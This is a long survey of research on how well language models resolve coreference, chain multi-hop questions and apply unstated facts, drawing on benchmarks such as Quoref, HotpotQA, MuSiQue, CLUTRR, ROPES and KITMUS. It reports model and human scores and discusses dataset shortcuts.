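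Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, tested coreference more directly. They proposed that to answer a question such as "Who was born in Hawaii?", a reader should interpret the question, find the matching statement in the passage ("He was born in Hawaii"), and resolve "he". To test the last step, they wrote 100 edited passages from Quoref's development set. Each has a new sentence that makes the fact the question asks about apply to a new person instead, while the old answer stays in the text.

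In one passage the composer Górecki says he had "an aunt in Auschwitz". The edited passage gives him a nephew named Mike Wazowski and continues "He had an aunt in Auschwitz". The question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there, and the answer changes from Górecki to Wazowski. Górecki is still the main figure in the passage, so a model that returns the most frequently mentioned entity cannot answer both versions correctly.

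All five models they tested did worse on the edited passages. F1 fell from 82.5 to 39.2 for the smaller BERT, from 86.2 to 50.8 for the larger BERT, and from 92.0 to 70.7 for the larger RoBERTa. When they instead changed questions like "Which film came out earlier?" to ask which came out later, RoBERTa's score fell only from 99.4 to 98.9.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow the expected steps for coreference. This seems fair for the smaller BERT but less so for RoBERTa, which scored 70.7 on the edited passages. A model that always chose the main character would score close to zero on them, so RoBERTa must have been tracking who did what in some way, even if not reliably.

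They also tried to find out which words the models were using. Saliency methods score each input word by how much it affects the output. The researchers checked whether the mentions in the relevant coreference chain scored higher than the other words when a model had answered both the original and the edited question. They used two methods, which gave opposite results. When they masked words one at a time and measured the effect, larger models depended on the chain more often (70 percent of cases for RoBERTa and 33 percent for the smallest BERT). When they used the network's gradients, larger models did so less often (33 percent for RoBERTa and 83 percent for the smallest BERT). The researchers suspect that the gradient method may be unreliable, but they can't rule out that it is right.

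Their last experiment is probably the best evidence that high scores reflect more than simple guessing. They wrote a program that picks the sentence most like the question and returns a name of the matching type, such as a person for "who" or a place for "where". The best version had an F1 of 21.5 on Quoref. Even the smallest BERT, a much weaker model than any in the 2020 rankings, had 50.9.

### Do the harder tests have quirks of their own?

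A model can lose points on the new tests without having a problem with coreference. One student wrote all the questions, some of which are awkward ("Who did release an EP called Sect In Sgt?"), and the reference answers follow that student's habits. An inserted sentence about Mike Wazowski may also read strangely in a passage about a composer.

The way to check this is to give the tests to people. Here the three studies differ:

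| Test | Model | F1 on Quoref | F1 on the harder test | Check with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | RoBERTa with tagging | 84.1 | 66.5 | all 50 questions sampled were answerable |
| New questions | RoBERTa, larger | 79.6 | 64.4 | the same |
| Contrast sets | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4 |
| Contrast sets | RoBERTa with tagging | 84.7 | 73.4 | the same |
| Contrast sets | RoBERTa, larger | 79.7 | 70.0 | the same |
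| Inserted sentences | RoBERTa, larger | 92.0 | 70.7 | none reported |

Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 pairs of original and edited questions, with nobody answering a question they had written. Their F1 was 6.8 points lower on the edited questions, the largest fall on any of the four datasets they checked this way. They describe human performance as comparable on both, but 6.8 points is almost half of XLNet's fall of 15.1. It is more than half of the falls that Wu and colleagues found on the same contrast sets for the tagging model (11.3) and the larger RoBERTa (9.7). So for the better models, perhaps only three to five points of the fall reflect a weakness that people don't share, and the human sample is small enough that even this estimate is uncertain.

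The 200 new questions have no human F1 score. Wu and colleagues drew 50 of them at random and found that a person could answer all 50, so it is unlikely that more than about 6 percent of the set is unanswerable. Unanswerable questions alone therefore can't explain a fall of 15 to 18 points. But a person can answer a question correctly without matching the reference wording, and the people who answered Quoref's own test questions matched it exactly only 87 percent of the time.

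The objection has some force against each test alone, but less against all three together. Scores fell on all three, and the tests are unlikely to share the same quirks because a student, a group of dataset specialists and another team of researchers wrote them by different methods.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that passing a contrast set can't confirm that a model has an ability, since nobody can write out every possible variation, although failing one does show that the model lacks the ability, at least around that example. The same is true of Quoref. A model with an F1 of 86 has passed a test with known gaps, and each of the harder tests closes only some of them.

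### Coreference tests and large language models

Fine-tuned models of this kind are no longer the strongest systems, but tests of coreference may not have become more informative for their successors. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, argues that these tests often support narrower conclusions than researchers draw from them. Porada borrows the idea of measurement validity from the social sciences. Researchers can't observe the ability to resolve coreference directly, so they infer it from test scores. If those scores measure a single ability, different tests should rank models in the same order.

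Porada tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically to find coreference links. Each had to choose between two candidate antecedents for a pronoun. Some pronouns came from ordinary text and others from Winograd schemas, sentence pairs that researchers wrote to be especially hard, like the one about the city council and the demonstrators. On the original 273 Winograd problems, Llama was right 82 percent of the time and Maverick 71 percent. Maverick did better on ordinary text, scoring 94 percent to Llama's 88 on PreCo, a dataset built from English exam texts, and 90 to 84 on another collection.

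So success on a set designed to be hard did not mean success on supposedly easier cases. Winograd problems and ordinary pronouns seem to require partly different abilities. Solving a Winograd problem depends on judging which reading is more plausible, which is close to what a language model learns when it predicts words. Porada also combined the two systems, using Maverick for entities with more than two mentions and Llama for the rest. The combination matched or slightly beat the better of the two on three datasets. This fits the Quoref results, where trained models did best on the entities that a passage mentions most.

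These results can't show how well the models of late 2026 would do, since those models are far stronger than Llama 3.1. But for any model, a good score on one coreference test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

A second problem is that datasets define coreference differently. One PreCo text mentions trees in general, then describes how holes form in the ground and "trees fall into them and die". PreCo's annotators marked the two mentions as coreferring. OntoNotes, the collection behind CoNLL-2012, usually does not count general mentions like these, and a model trained on it did not link them. An evaluation that scores this as an error penalises the model for having learned a different definition.

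Some of the difference between the shortcut figures for Quoref and CoNLL-2012 may come from how the two datasets define coreference. Dasigi and colleagues deliberately used a looser definition for Quoref than that of OntoNotes, the corpus behind CoNLL-2012, so that crowdworkers could ask about links that a linguist might not mark.

Quoref also cannot test whether a model recognises an unclear reference, because every question has an answer. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 using 1,930 short sentences. In about half, the meaning favours one person, as in "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client". In the rest it does not, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him". With suitable prompts, the models could pick the right person in the clear sentences or recognise the unclear ones, but could not do both well with the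 same prompt.

When Shore and colleagues gave the models the instructions that human participants had received, GPT-4o chose the favoured person in 79.5 percent of the clear sentences, compared with 76.8 percent for people, counting both "probably" and "definitely" answers. But its answers changed much less than people's did when the sentences became ambiguous. It also did better when the names and pronouns were male. Counting only "definitely" answers, its accuracy was 52.3 percent on the male sentences and 34.9 percent on the female ones, compared with 52.9 and 49.1 percent for people. A model can therefore match people on average and still depend on a cue that has nothing to do with who the pronoun refers to.

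## Can a model answer each part of a question and still miss the whole?

Yes. Some language models correctly state that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, but answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Researchers find such failures by asking a model each step of a question separately and then asking the whole question. For "How does Arieh's wife die?", the steps are "Who is Arieh's wife?" and "How does Fania die?" If a model answers both steps correctly but gets the whole question wrong, it had every fact it needed but did not combine them.

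In the same tests, models also do the opposite, answering the whole question correctly but getting one of its parts wrong. This was very common on the first large multi-hop datasets, where a model could often skip a step, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can chain steps.

### Skipping a hop in HotpotQA

HotpotQA gives the model ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the question's author used, and eight are distractors, which a search program chose because they share words with the question.

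In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT to read each paragraph separately and propose an answer, then returned the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published model. When the researchers cut every question to five tokens, starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.1.

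One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in Congo protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer the question without the paragraph about the reserve.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required both hops. In 35 the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question, and in 26 the question contained more clues than a reader needed. Another 8 did not involve two hops, and 4 had faulty answers. People could also answer without both hops. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students had an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of the gold paragraphs.

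Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without using the others. The sentence it ranked highest contained the answer for 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 percent for a random choice. This overstates how many questions such a model could answer, because picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. It still suggests that word overlap is enough to locate many of the answers.

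Neither result covers the whole dataset. About a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons, such as which of two writers was born first. On comparisons that clearly needed both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model scored close to chance.

These experiments show that a model *could* skip a hop. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether ordinary models actually do. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and nobody else in the ten paragraphs received an IFFHS title that year. Jiang and Bansal added a copy of the answer paragraph with another person's name and the title "World's Best Defender". The new person isn't Kasper's father, so the right answer stays the same, but a model now has to know who the father is to choose between the two titles.

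Adding such paragraphs lowered a strong model's exact match score from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96.3 percent of the new errors, its answer included text from an added paragraph. Training on similar examples raised the score to 37.7.

A model can recover this way without learning to chain. Min and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their single-paragraph model, with distractors chosen to fool it. Its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, and retraining raised it to 60.1. The model still could not connect two paragraphs, so it must have learned new one-paragraph cues.

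### Right answers with a wrong part

In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used an automatic method to split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions, then had people check and correct the results. They tested three of the best models of the time on both the full questions and the sub-questions. The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome, judged by exact match.

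| Outcome | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right, both parts right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Whole right, at least one part wrong | 35.1 | 31.8 | 26.5 |
| Whole wrong, both parts right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Whole wrong, at least one part wrong | 37.0 | 33.9 | 43.2 |

Models got at least one part wrong in 50 to 60 percent of the questions they answered correctly. For example, a model correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. When asked which film that was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues suggest that it found the year by matching the band's name.

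Some of these inconsistencies come from scoring. Exact match counts "1986 to 2013" as wrong when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". Under a more lenient rule, between 38 and 49 percent of the correct answers still came with a wrong answer to a sub-question. The models may also have handled the short sub-questions badly because they were tuned on longer ones. A wrong sub-answer therefore doesn't prove that the model skipped that step, but given the single-paragraph results, skipping is the most likely explanation for many of these cases.

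Newer models also show a mismatch between answering a whole question and answering its parts. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Kawabata and Sugawara, in which language models answered reading questions correctly but often went wrong on sub-questions about the reasons. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered two-hop questions correctly without answering the parts correctly. It also reports that models answered both parts correctly but missed the whole question at rates of up to 18 percent.

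In the table, only 3 to 5 percent of questions fall into that reverse category. The models didn't need to chain steps to answer many of the questions, so this low percentage may make them look better at chaining than they are.

### How MuSiQue tries to block the shortcut

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a calculation about a model that gets any single step right with probability *p*. If the model works through all *k* steps, it gets the whole question right with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. For *p* = 0.8, this is 0.64 with two steps, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four. If the model can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, skipping them is more likely to give the right answer whenever *r* is larger than *p<sup>k</sup>*, and the advantage grows as questions get longer. A dataset that tests chaining must therefore keep *r*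 small.

MuSiQue took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other question. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

To check that the steps depended on each other, they hid the linking name, leaving a question such as "Who succeeded ___?" They gave the masked question to fine-tuned models, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors, and discarded it if the models could usually find the answer. Only 26.5 percent of the questions passed. They also removed opening questions that models could answer without any text.

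The dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote the final wording of the questions. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, so they are harder to rule out. The training and test sets share no sub-questions, intermediate answers or supporting paragraphs.

People scored an F1 of 78.0 on a sample, and the best fine-tuned model scored 49.8. This 28-point gap is about three times the gap on earlier datasets. A single-paragraph model scored 32.0, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA with the same amount of training data.

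A model that cannot chain scores 32.0, so some hops can still be skipped. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated their filter with models trained on the finished dataset, 21 percent of the final steps failed it. Much like the filter used to build Quoref, theirs also removes questions that transformers find easy, which widens the gap between people and transformers for reasons that may have nothing to do with chaining. An older, non-transformer network scored even lower (13.6), so the questions are also hard for other kinds of model.

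Trivedi and colleagues' best model splits a question into sub-questions and answers them in order. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. If we treat F1 as a probability, which is only roughly right, the two-hop score implies a *p* of 0.76, and *p<sup>k</sup>* then predicts 44 for three hops and 34 for four. So this model loses accuracy about as fast as one that chains imperfect steps. A model trained to answer in one go stayed at around 42 whatever the number of hops, as we would expect if it often skipped to the last step, since *r* does not depend on *k*.

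### The compositionality gap

MuSiQue supplies the facts in the text. A similar test uses stored facts instead. Press and colleagues introduced its main measure in 2022, when they tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model misses among those whose parts it answers correctly:

gap = (questions with all parts right but the whole wrong) / (questions with all parts right)

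*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has numbers small enough to work through. It tests small open models on 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly, but only 12 of the combined questions. Its gap is therefore 8/20, or 40 percent. Gemma-3-1B also knew every hop and got 11 combined questions right, for a gap of 45 percent. Their typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, as in "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. (RoBERTa's "Beyoncé", in answer to the question about her last name, has the same form.)

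The gap also depends on wording. When the researchers rephrased the combined questions, Qwen got 14 right and its gap fell to 30 percent, even though it had the same facts both times.

Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that it did shrink with size, but then levelled off. They gave models ten solved examples and a new input. In one task, the input was a book title and the model had to give the author's year of birth. Their results are averages over four such tasks, with 100 test inputs each.

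| Comparison | Gap before (%) | Gap after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49 | 18 |

The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. These gaps may be somewhat overestimated, because the prompts contained no instructions and a model that could combine the facts could still fail to work out the task from the examples.

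The gap can be far larger for facts that a model has learned only separately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models fine-tuned on one-hop questions answered them almost perfectly but scored at chance on two-hop and three-hop questions, at every model size tried.

### Results from 2026

Current models are much better than their predecessors at combining stored facts without written reasoning, but they still miss many questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which Greenblatt posted in January 2026, tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop ones right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent.

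When the supplied text contains the necessary facts, the gap between people and models has largely closed. Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, ran five frontier models on 300 questions from each of three datasets in October 2026. The questions in the third, 2WikiMultiHopQA, were generated largely by rule. The table compares the models' F1 with Trivedi and colleagues' published scores for people and fine-tuned models.

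| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuned Longformer, all paragraphs | 78.4 | 87.7 | 42.3 |
| Five frontier models, October 2026 | 78.9–82.6 | 81.5–90.8 | 74.5–78.6 |

The frontier models had a harder version of the task, with about 35 to 45 paragraphs per question instead of 10 or 20. The question samples also differ, so a gap of a few points between people and models means nothing. But the rise from about 50 to more than 74 on MuSiQue is far too large to be due to sampling.

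It is harder to tell whether these models needed written reasoning. GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran with reasoning on because the services Sánchez and colleagues used had no way to switch it off. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran with a reasoning budget of zero and scored higher on MuSiQue, with an exact match of 67.0 against their 59.3 and 58.0. However, its replies averaged 207 tokens on MuSiQue, compared with 36 on HotpotQA. A short answer and a list of sources hardly take 207 tokens, so it probably wrote out some of its steps anyway.

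In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On three benchmarks of mathematics, logic and language, between 32 and 43 percent of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and many of these contained reasoning. To get a direct answer, they had to write the start of the reply themselves and cut the model off shortly afterwards.

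On HotpotQA with its ten paragraphs, chain of thought added a median of only 0.7 points. These models may be able to link two paragraphs without writing out their reasoning, or they may not need the link to answer the questions. HotpotQA still has shortcuts, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a failure to chain can mean

A model can miss a multi-hop question because it fails to find the facts, even when they are all in the text. Sánchez and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on the same 200 MuSiQue questions with different sets of paragraphs. Its exact match was 68.0 with only the paragraphs it needed and 52.5 with the full set of about 45. The questions required the same reasoning steps both times, so the 15.5-point drop came from having to search among distractors.

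Liang and Surdeanu (2020), in *Do Transformers Dream of Inference*, removed the search. They fine-tuned a small T5, a model that generates text, to write the conclusion that follows from two given science facts. They judged 31 of 87 conclusions perfect, 11 acceptable and 45 unacceptable. The model did well when it only had to substitute one term for another, such as "precipitation" for "rain". It did badly on less mechanical combinations. Given that all cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish) are aquatic and have hydrostatic skeletons, it concluded that all aquatic animals have such skeletons. But two facts often support several conclusions, and the number of perfect answers rose to 43 when the researchers added hints about which words to use. So part of the failure came from ambiguity about which conclusion the researchers wanted.

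Shortcuts distort the results in the other direction by hiding failures, whether the model uses stored facts or supplied text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have seen the first entity and the final answer together in training, and so can connect them without the bridge entity. They excluded questions for which this might have happened.

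By a rough calculation, a model that can use shortcuts may fail to chain the parts of a question much more often than its wrong answers show. Among the questions whose parts a model gets right, let *c* be the share on which it chains them, and assume that it then always answers correctly. On the others, let *r* be the probability that it still gets the answer. The gap, which is the share of these questions that it gets wrong as a whole, is then (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). DFGN, one of the three models that Tang and colleagues tested, got both parts right on 27.9 percent of questions, including 4.9 percent on which it missed the whole, so its gap is 17.6 percent. The single-paragraph model's F1 on HotpotQA suggests an *r* of about two thirds. That makes 1 − *c* equal to 0.176 / 0.333, or 0.53, so DFGN would have failed to chain on about half of these questions, three times the gap.

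A large gap under one wording is good evidence that a model did not combine facts it can give separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of networks' internal workings that support this reading, in which models often find the bridge entity but then don't use it. But the gap doesn't show that a model is unable to combine the facts, because rephrasing the question sometimes gets the right answer. A small gap is evidence of chaining only where the shortcuts are blocked.

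The sub-questions may be the most useful part of this method for the Quoref failures. If a model fails on both "How does Arieh's wife die?" and "Who is Arieh's wife?", it is missing the first fact rather than failing to combine two facts, because the passage doesn't state that Arieh and Fania are married.

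## What happens when a step needs a relation or fact the passage does not state?

Fine-tuned models often got steps wrong that needed a relation or fact the passage did not state, sometimes even when they had the fact stored. In the clearest experiment, a model did not use the missing facts it had stored until it had trained on two thousand similar questions.

A model that cannot say who Arieh's wife is could be failing in one of three ways:

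- It may never have learned that the parents of a child are usually married. This is a failure to know.
- It may have learned this, but nothing in the question or the passage leads it to use the rule. This is a failure to notice that the rule is needed.
- It may have the rule and both passage facts available and still not put them together. This is a failure to combine.

All three cases can produce the same wrong answer, such as RoBERTa's "Beyoncé" when asked for the singer's last name. To tell the cases apart, researchers ask for the fact by itself, tell the model which fact it needs, or write the fact into the passage.

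### Deducing a family relation

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a test built entirely from family relations. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The model has to work out how Brett and Jim are related. Boyd is Frank's brother, so Brett is also Boyd's father and therefore Jim's grandfather. Reaching this answer takes three facts from the story and two rules about families that the story doesn't state.

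To write each story, a program draws a random family tree, picks a relation between two people, and works backwards to a chain of *k* facts that implies it. It then puts the facts into words using short paraphrases from a set of 6,016 written by crowdworkers, which it can join into longer stories. The model chooses its answer from 22 relations. Sinha and colleagues trained models on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and tested them on chains of up to ten. They also kept a fifth of the paraphrases and a tenth of the longer rule combinations out of training, so the test included unfamiliar wording and logic.

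A graph network trained for comparison received the facts as a graph of people and relations instead of text. On chains of two and three facts, it was right every time. The best text model, BERT with a small recurrent network on top, was right 67 percent of the time, and BERT with only a simple classifier on top was right 37 percent. Every model got worse as the chains grew longer.

The 37 percent figure is a poor guide to how the Quoref models behave, because Sinha and colleagues froze BERT's pretrained parameters and trained only the layers on top, whereas fine-tuning on Quoref adjusts the whole network.

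The text models could have trailed the graph network because of trouble with reading or with reasoning. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller set of paraphrases and used the same ones in training and testing. The models still had to handle new combinations of rules, but the wording was now familiar. The text models became competitive with the graph network, so most of their trouble had been in extracting facts from unfamiliar sentences. The researchers also warn that models can exploit repeated wording to reach the right answer, so the control may make the text models look better at logic than they are.

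The graph network was less robust than its perfect score suggests. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 24 percent when the stories included true but unnecessary facts that linked the two people by a second route. After training on stories with such facts, its accuracy rose to 98 percent.

People find long chains hard too. Crowdworkers averaged 1 minute 23 seconds per story and got 85 percent of the two-fact stories right, but only 41 percent of the six-fact ones. Trained annotators with pen and paper took about six minutes and got everything right.

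CLUTRR does not include the inference that Arieh's question needs, which is that two people who share a child are married. Sinha and colleagues kept only rules that always hold in their simplified families, such as that a sibling's parent is one's own parent, and none of these rules can be used to infer a marriage. The inference from a shared child is likely but not certain, so it does not suit a test in which each story has one certain answer.

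Recent models can attempt CLUTRR without any training on it. *PBEBench* (2025) tested a range of open models this way and found that those trained to reason in writing generally did better, though by a fairly small margin. The accuracy of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models peaked at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting, they more often failed to finish reasoning and gave no answer.

### Working out which fact a question needs

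Every question in CLUTRR is about kinship, so the kind of fact needed is always the same. Other questions don't indicate what kind of fact to look for. To answer "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?", a reader has to realise that they need to compare the year Linnaeus died with the year the book came out, though the question mentions neither date.

Katz, Geva and Berant (2022), in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, tested this step separately. They collected 615 yes/no questions and true/false statements from three datasets. Crowdworkers marked the relevant concepts in each and named the property a reader would need to look up for each concept, such as "year of death" for Linnaeus. The researchers showed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 sixteen solved examples and asked it to do the same for new questions.

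GPT-3 recovered 53, 54 and 59 percent of the relations on the three datasets. Given only the list of concepts, without the question, it recovered 32, 33 and 19 percent, so much of its performance depended on the question. These figures rely on an automatic measure of whether two phrases mean the same thing. In a check on 100 examples, the measure rejected 12 percent of true matches and accepted 5 percent of false ones.

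Katz and colleagues then gave GPT-3 the correct relations along with each question and asked for the answer. Accuracy did not improve on any of the three datasets. Having GPT-3 write out its own relations first improved accuracy on one of them by 4.5 percent. Across individual questions, finding the right relations had almost no correlation with getting the right answer.

For these questions, failing to notice the needed relation was therefore not the main obstacle, but the experiment does not show what was. The correct relation specifies that the model needs the year Linnaeus died but does not supply it, so GPT-3 may have lacked that date, or it may have had both dates and compared them wrongly. Supplying the dates as well would distinguish between these explanations.

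### Choosing an antecedent with outside knowledge

Resolving coreference can itself require outside knowledge, as in the Winograd problem about the city council and the demonstrators. *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus* (Emami, Trichelair and colleagues, 2018) contains 8,724 such sentences from Reddit, Wikipedia and film subtitles, including "Paul helped Lionel hide when he was pursued by the authorities." Grammatically, "he" could be either man, but a person who needs help hiding is probably the one being chased.

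Many of the sentences originally named a man and a woman, so the pronoun's gender showed which one it referred to. Emami and colleagues used this to label the 7,455 training sentences automatically, then changed one name so that both matched the pronoun. An annotator checked 100 of these labels and found 86 correct. For the 1,269 test sentences, the researchers kept only those on which at least five of six people agreed.

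People scored 92 percent on KnowRef, where random guessing would score 50. BERT, fine-tuned on the KnowRef training sentences, scored 61. C2F, a system built to find coreference links in whole documents, scored 65 percent after training on both KnowRef and CoNLL-2012, but that figure excludes the 19 percent of sentences where it did not choose between the two names. If it had guessed at random on those, its overall accuracy would have been about 61.5 percent, close to BERT's.

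The researchers then swapped the two names wherever they occurred, so that Lionel helped Paul hide. The correct answer changes, and a model that uses the situation should change its answer as well. BERT did so in 69 percent of cases. In a sentence about two cyclists, "Poulidor was no match for Merckx", BERT correctly chose Poulidor as the man who offered much resistance. After the swap it still chose Poulidor. (Both are real people, and Poulidor is famous for coming second, so a stored fact about the pair may have decided it.)

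Training on both the original and name-swapped versions of every sentence raised BERT's accuracy to 71 percent, and its answers changed with the names in 89 percent of cases. Swapping names adds no information about fugitives or the police, so the ten-point gain suggests that BERT already had some of the knowledge it needed but had been relying on the names instead. Missing knowledge could explain the remaining gap to human performance, though wrong labels in the training data probably lowered BERT's accuracy as well.

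### Applying a rule from the page

In ROPES (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019, *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*), a model doesn't need to recall the general rule because the background passage states it. Each question comes with such a passage, usually from a science textbook or Wikipedia, and a short made-up situation. One background passage states that flowers that attract animals are fertilized more efficiently than flowers that rely on wind. In the situation, a visitor to a national park learns that category A flowers spread pollen by wind and category B flowers by animals. The question is whether category B flowers are fertilized more or less efficiently than category A flowers. Writers often paired such a question with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer, so a model can't do well by always preferring "more".

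The dataset has 14,322 questions. The larger RoBERTa had a test F1 of 61.1 after fine-tuning, or 61.6 with extra training on school exam questions, against 89.0 for people. Since most questions have two sensible answers, Lin and colleagues consider this little better than guessing. (A later system, which *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) describes, did substantially better by working in several steps.)

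RoBERTa's test F1 was 60.4 without the background passage, almost the same as with it, so the model hardly used the rule in the passage on those questions. It did use the rule on the development questions, scoring 70.2 with the passage and 55.2 without. Only two crowdworkers wrote each of these sets, and Lin and colleagues found that models have difficulty with questions from writers whose questions they did not train on. So whether RoBERTa applies a stated rule may depend on how the writer phrases the question, which would make the ability weak.

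Lin and colleagues read 100 questions to see how the rule connects to the situation. In 67, the situation mentions the cause or effect explicitly. In 20, the wording differs a lot, and in the other 13, the reader needs a common-sense fact. For example, one background passage covers turning a liquid into a solid, while the situation has someone filling an ice tray. In the 67 explicit cases, the text contains both the rule and its connection to the situation, so missing knowledge can't explain a model's errors. The model either did not connect the rule to the situation or did not use it correctly to reach the answer.

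### KITMUS

The question about Arieh's wife needs both facts from the passage and a rule from outside it. Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues (2022) built coreference problems with this structure in *The KITMUS Test*. In one, Servin is a judge and Kea is a baker. They meet at a park, and after a long day of deciding cases in a law court, "he was happy to relax". To link "he" to Servin, a model needs a fact about an entity (Servin is a judge) and background knowledge (judges decide cases in courts).

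The fact about the entity is always in the passage, since the names are surnames drawn at random and no model could have stored their owners' jobs. The researchers varied the source of the background knowledge:

- **Stored only.** The passage gives each person's occupation, and the model has to supply what people in that occupation do.
- **Stored and stated.** The passage also contains sentences such as "The work of an astronomer is studying the stars and the universe."
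- **Stated only.** The passage describes an invented job, so the model cannot have stored anything about it. In one problem, the work of a "fangher" is "sparluing gobewly".

Each version has problems with two, three or four people to choose from, with 2,000 training and 2,000 test problems for each number. Neither the pronoun's gender nor the position of the names helps identify the right person. The test problems share no names, occupations, places or sentence templates with the training problems. Six people who tried a sample averaged above 90 percent accuracy on every version. When Arodi and colleagues removed the sentences that give the facts, accuracy fell below 10 percent, mostly because the participants said the problems could not be answered.

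The main systems were BERT4Coref, a coreference system built on BERT, and C2F, which uses an older pretrained network called ELMo. Both were first trained on OntoNotes, the standard coreference dataset. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the stored-only version, before and after training on KITMUS.

| System | Training | Two people | Three people | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Coref | OntoNotes | 43 | 18 | 14 |
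| BERT4Coref | KITMUS | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| C2F | OntoNotes | 34 | 18 | 13 |
| C2F | KITMUS | 52 | 28 | 48 |
| Random choice | none | 50 | 33 | 25 |

Before the special training, both systems did worse than chance, which was possible because they did not have to pick one of the names. A system that linked the pronoun to nothing scored zero on that problem.

Lack of knowledge does not explain BERT4Coref's early failure. Arodi and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "The work of a ___ is deciding cases in a law court" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the occupations in the test. BERT ranked the correct occupation first in 90 percent of cases. ELMo did so in only 45 percent, which may be part of the reason C2F did so much worse.

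The training can't have supplied the missing facts either, because the test occupations were new, so it must have changed how BERT4Coref used facts it already had. This is consistent with the model having failed to detect that those facts were needed. Its coreference training had been on ordinary text, where gender, number and position usually identify the referent, so it had little reason to use the facts it had about judges. But the KITMUS passages are also oddly written, with a list of occupations, a chance meeting and an irrelevant remark about the place. Some of the rise from 14 to 94 percent may come from the model adapting to that format.

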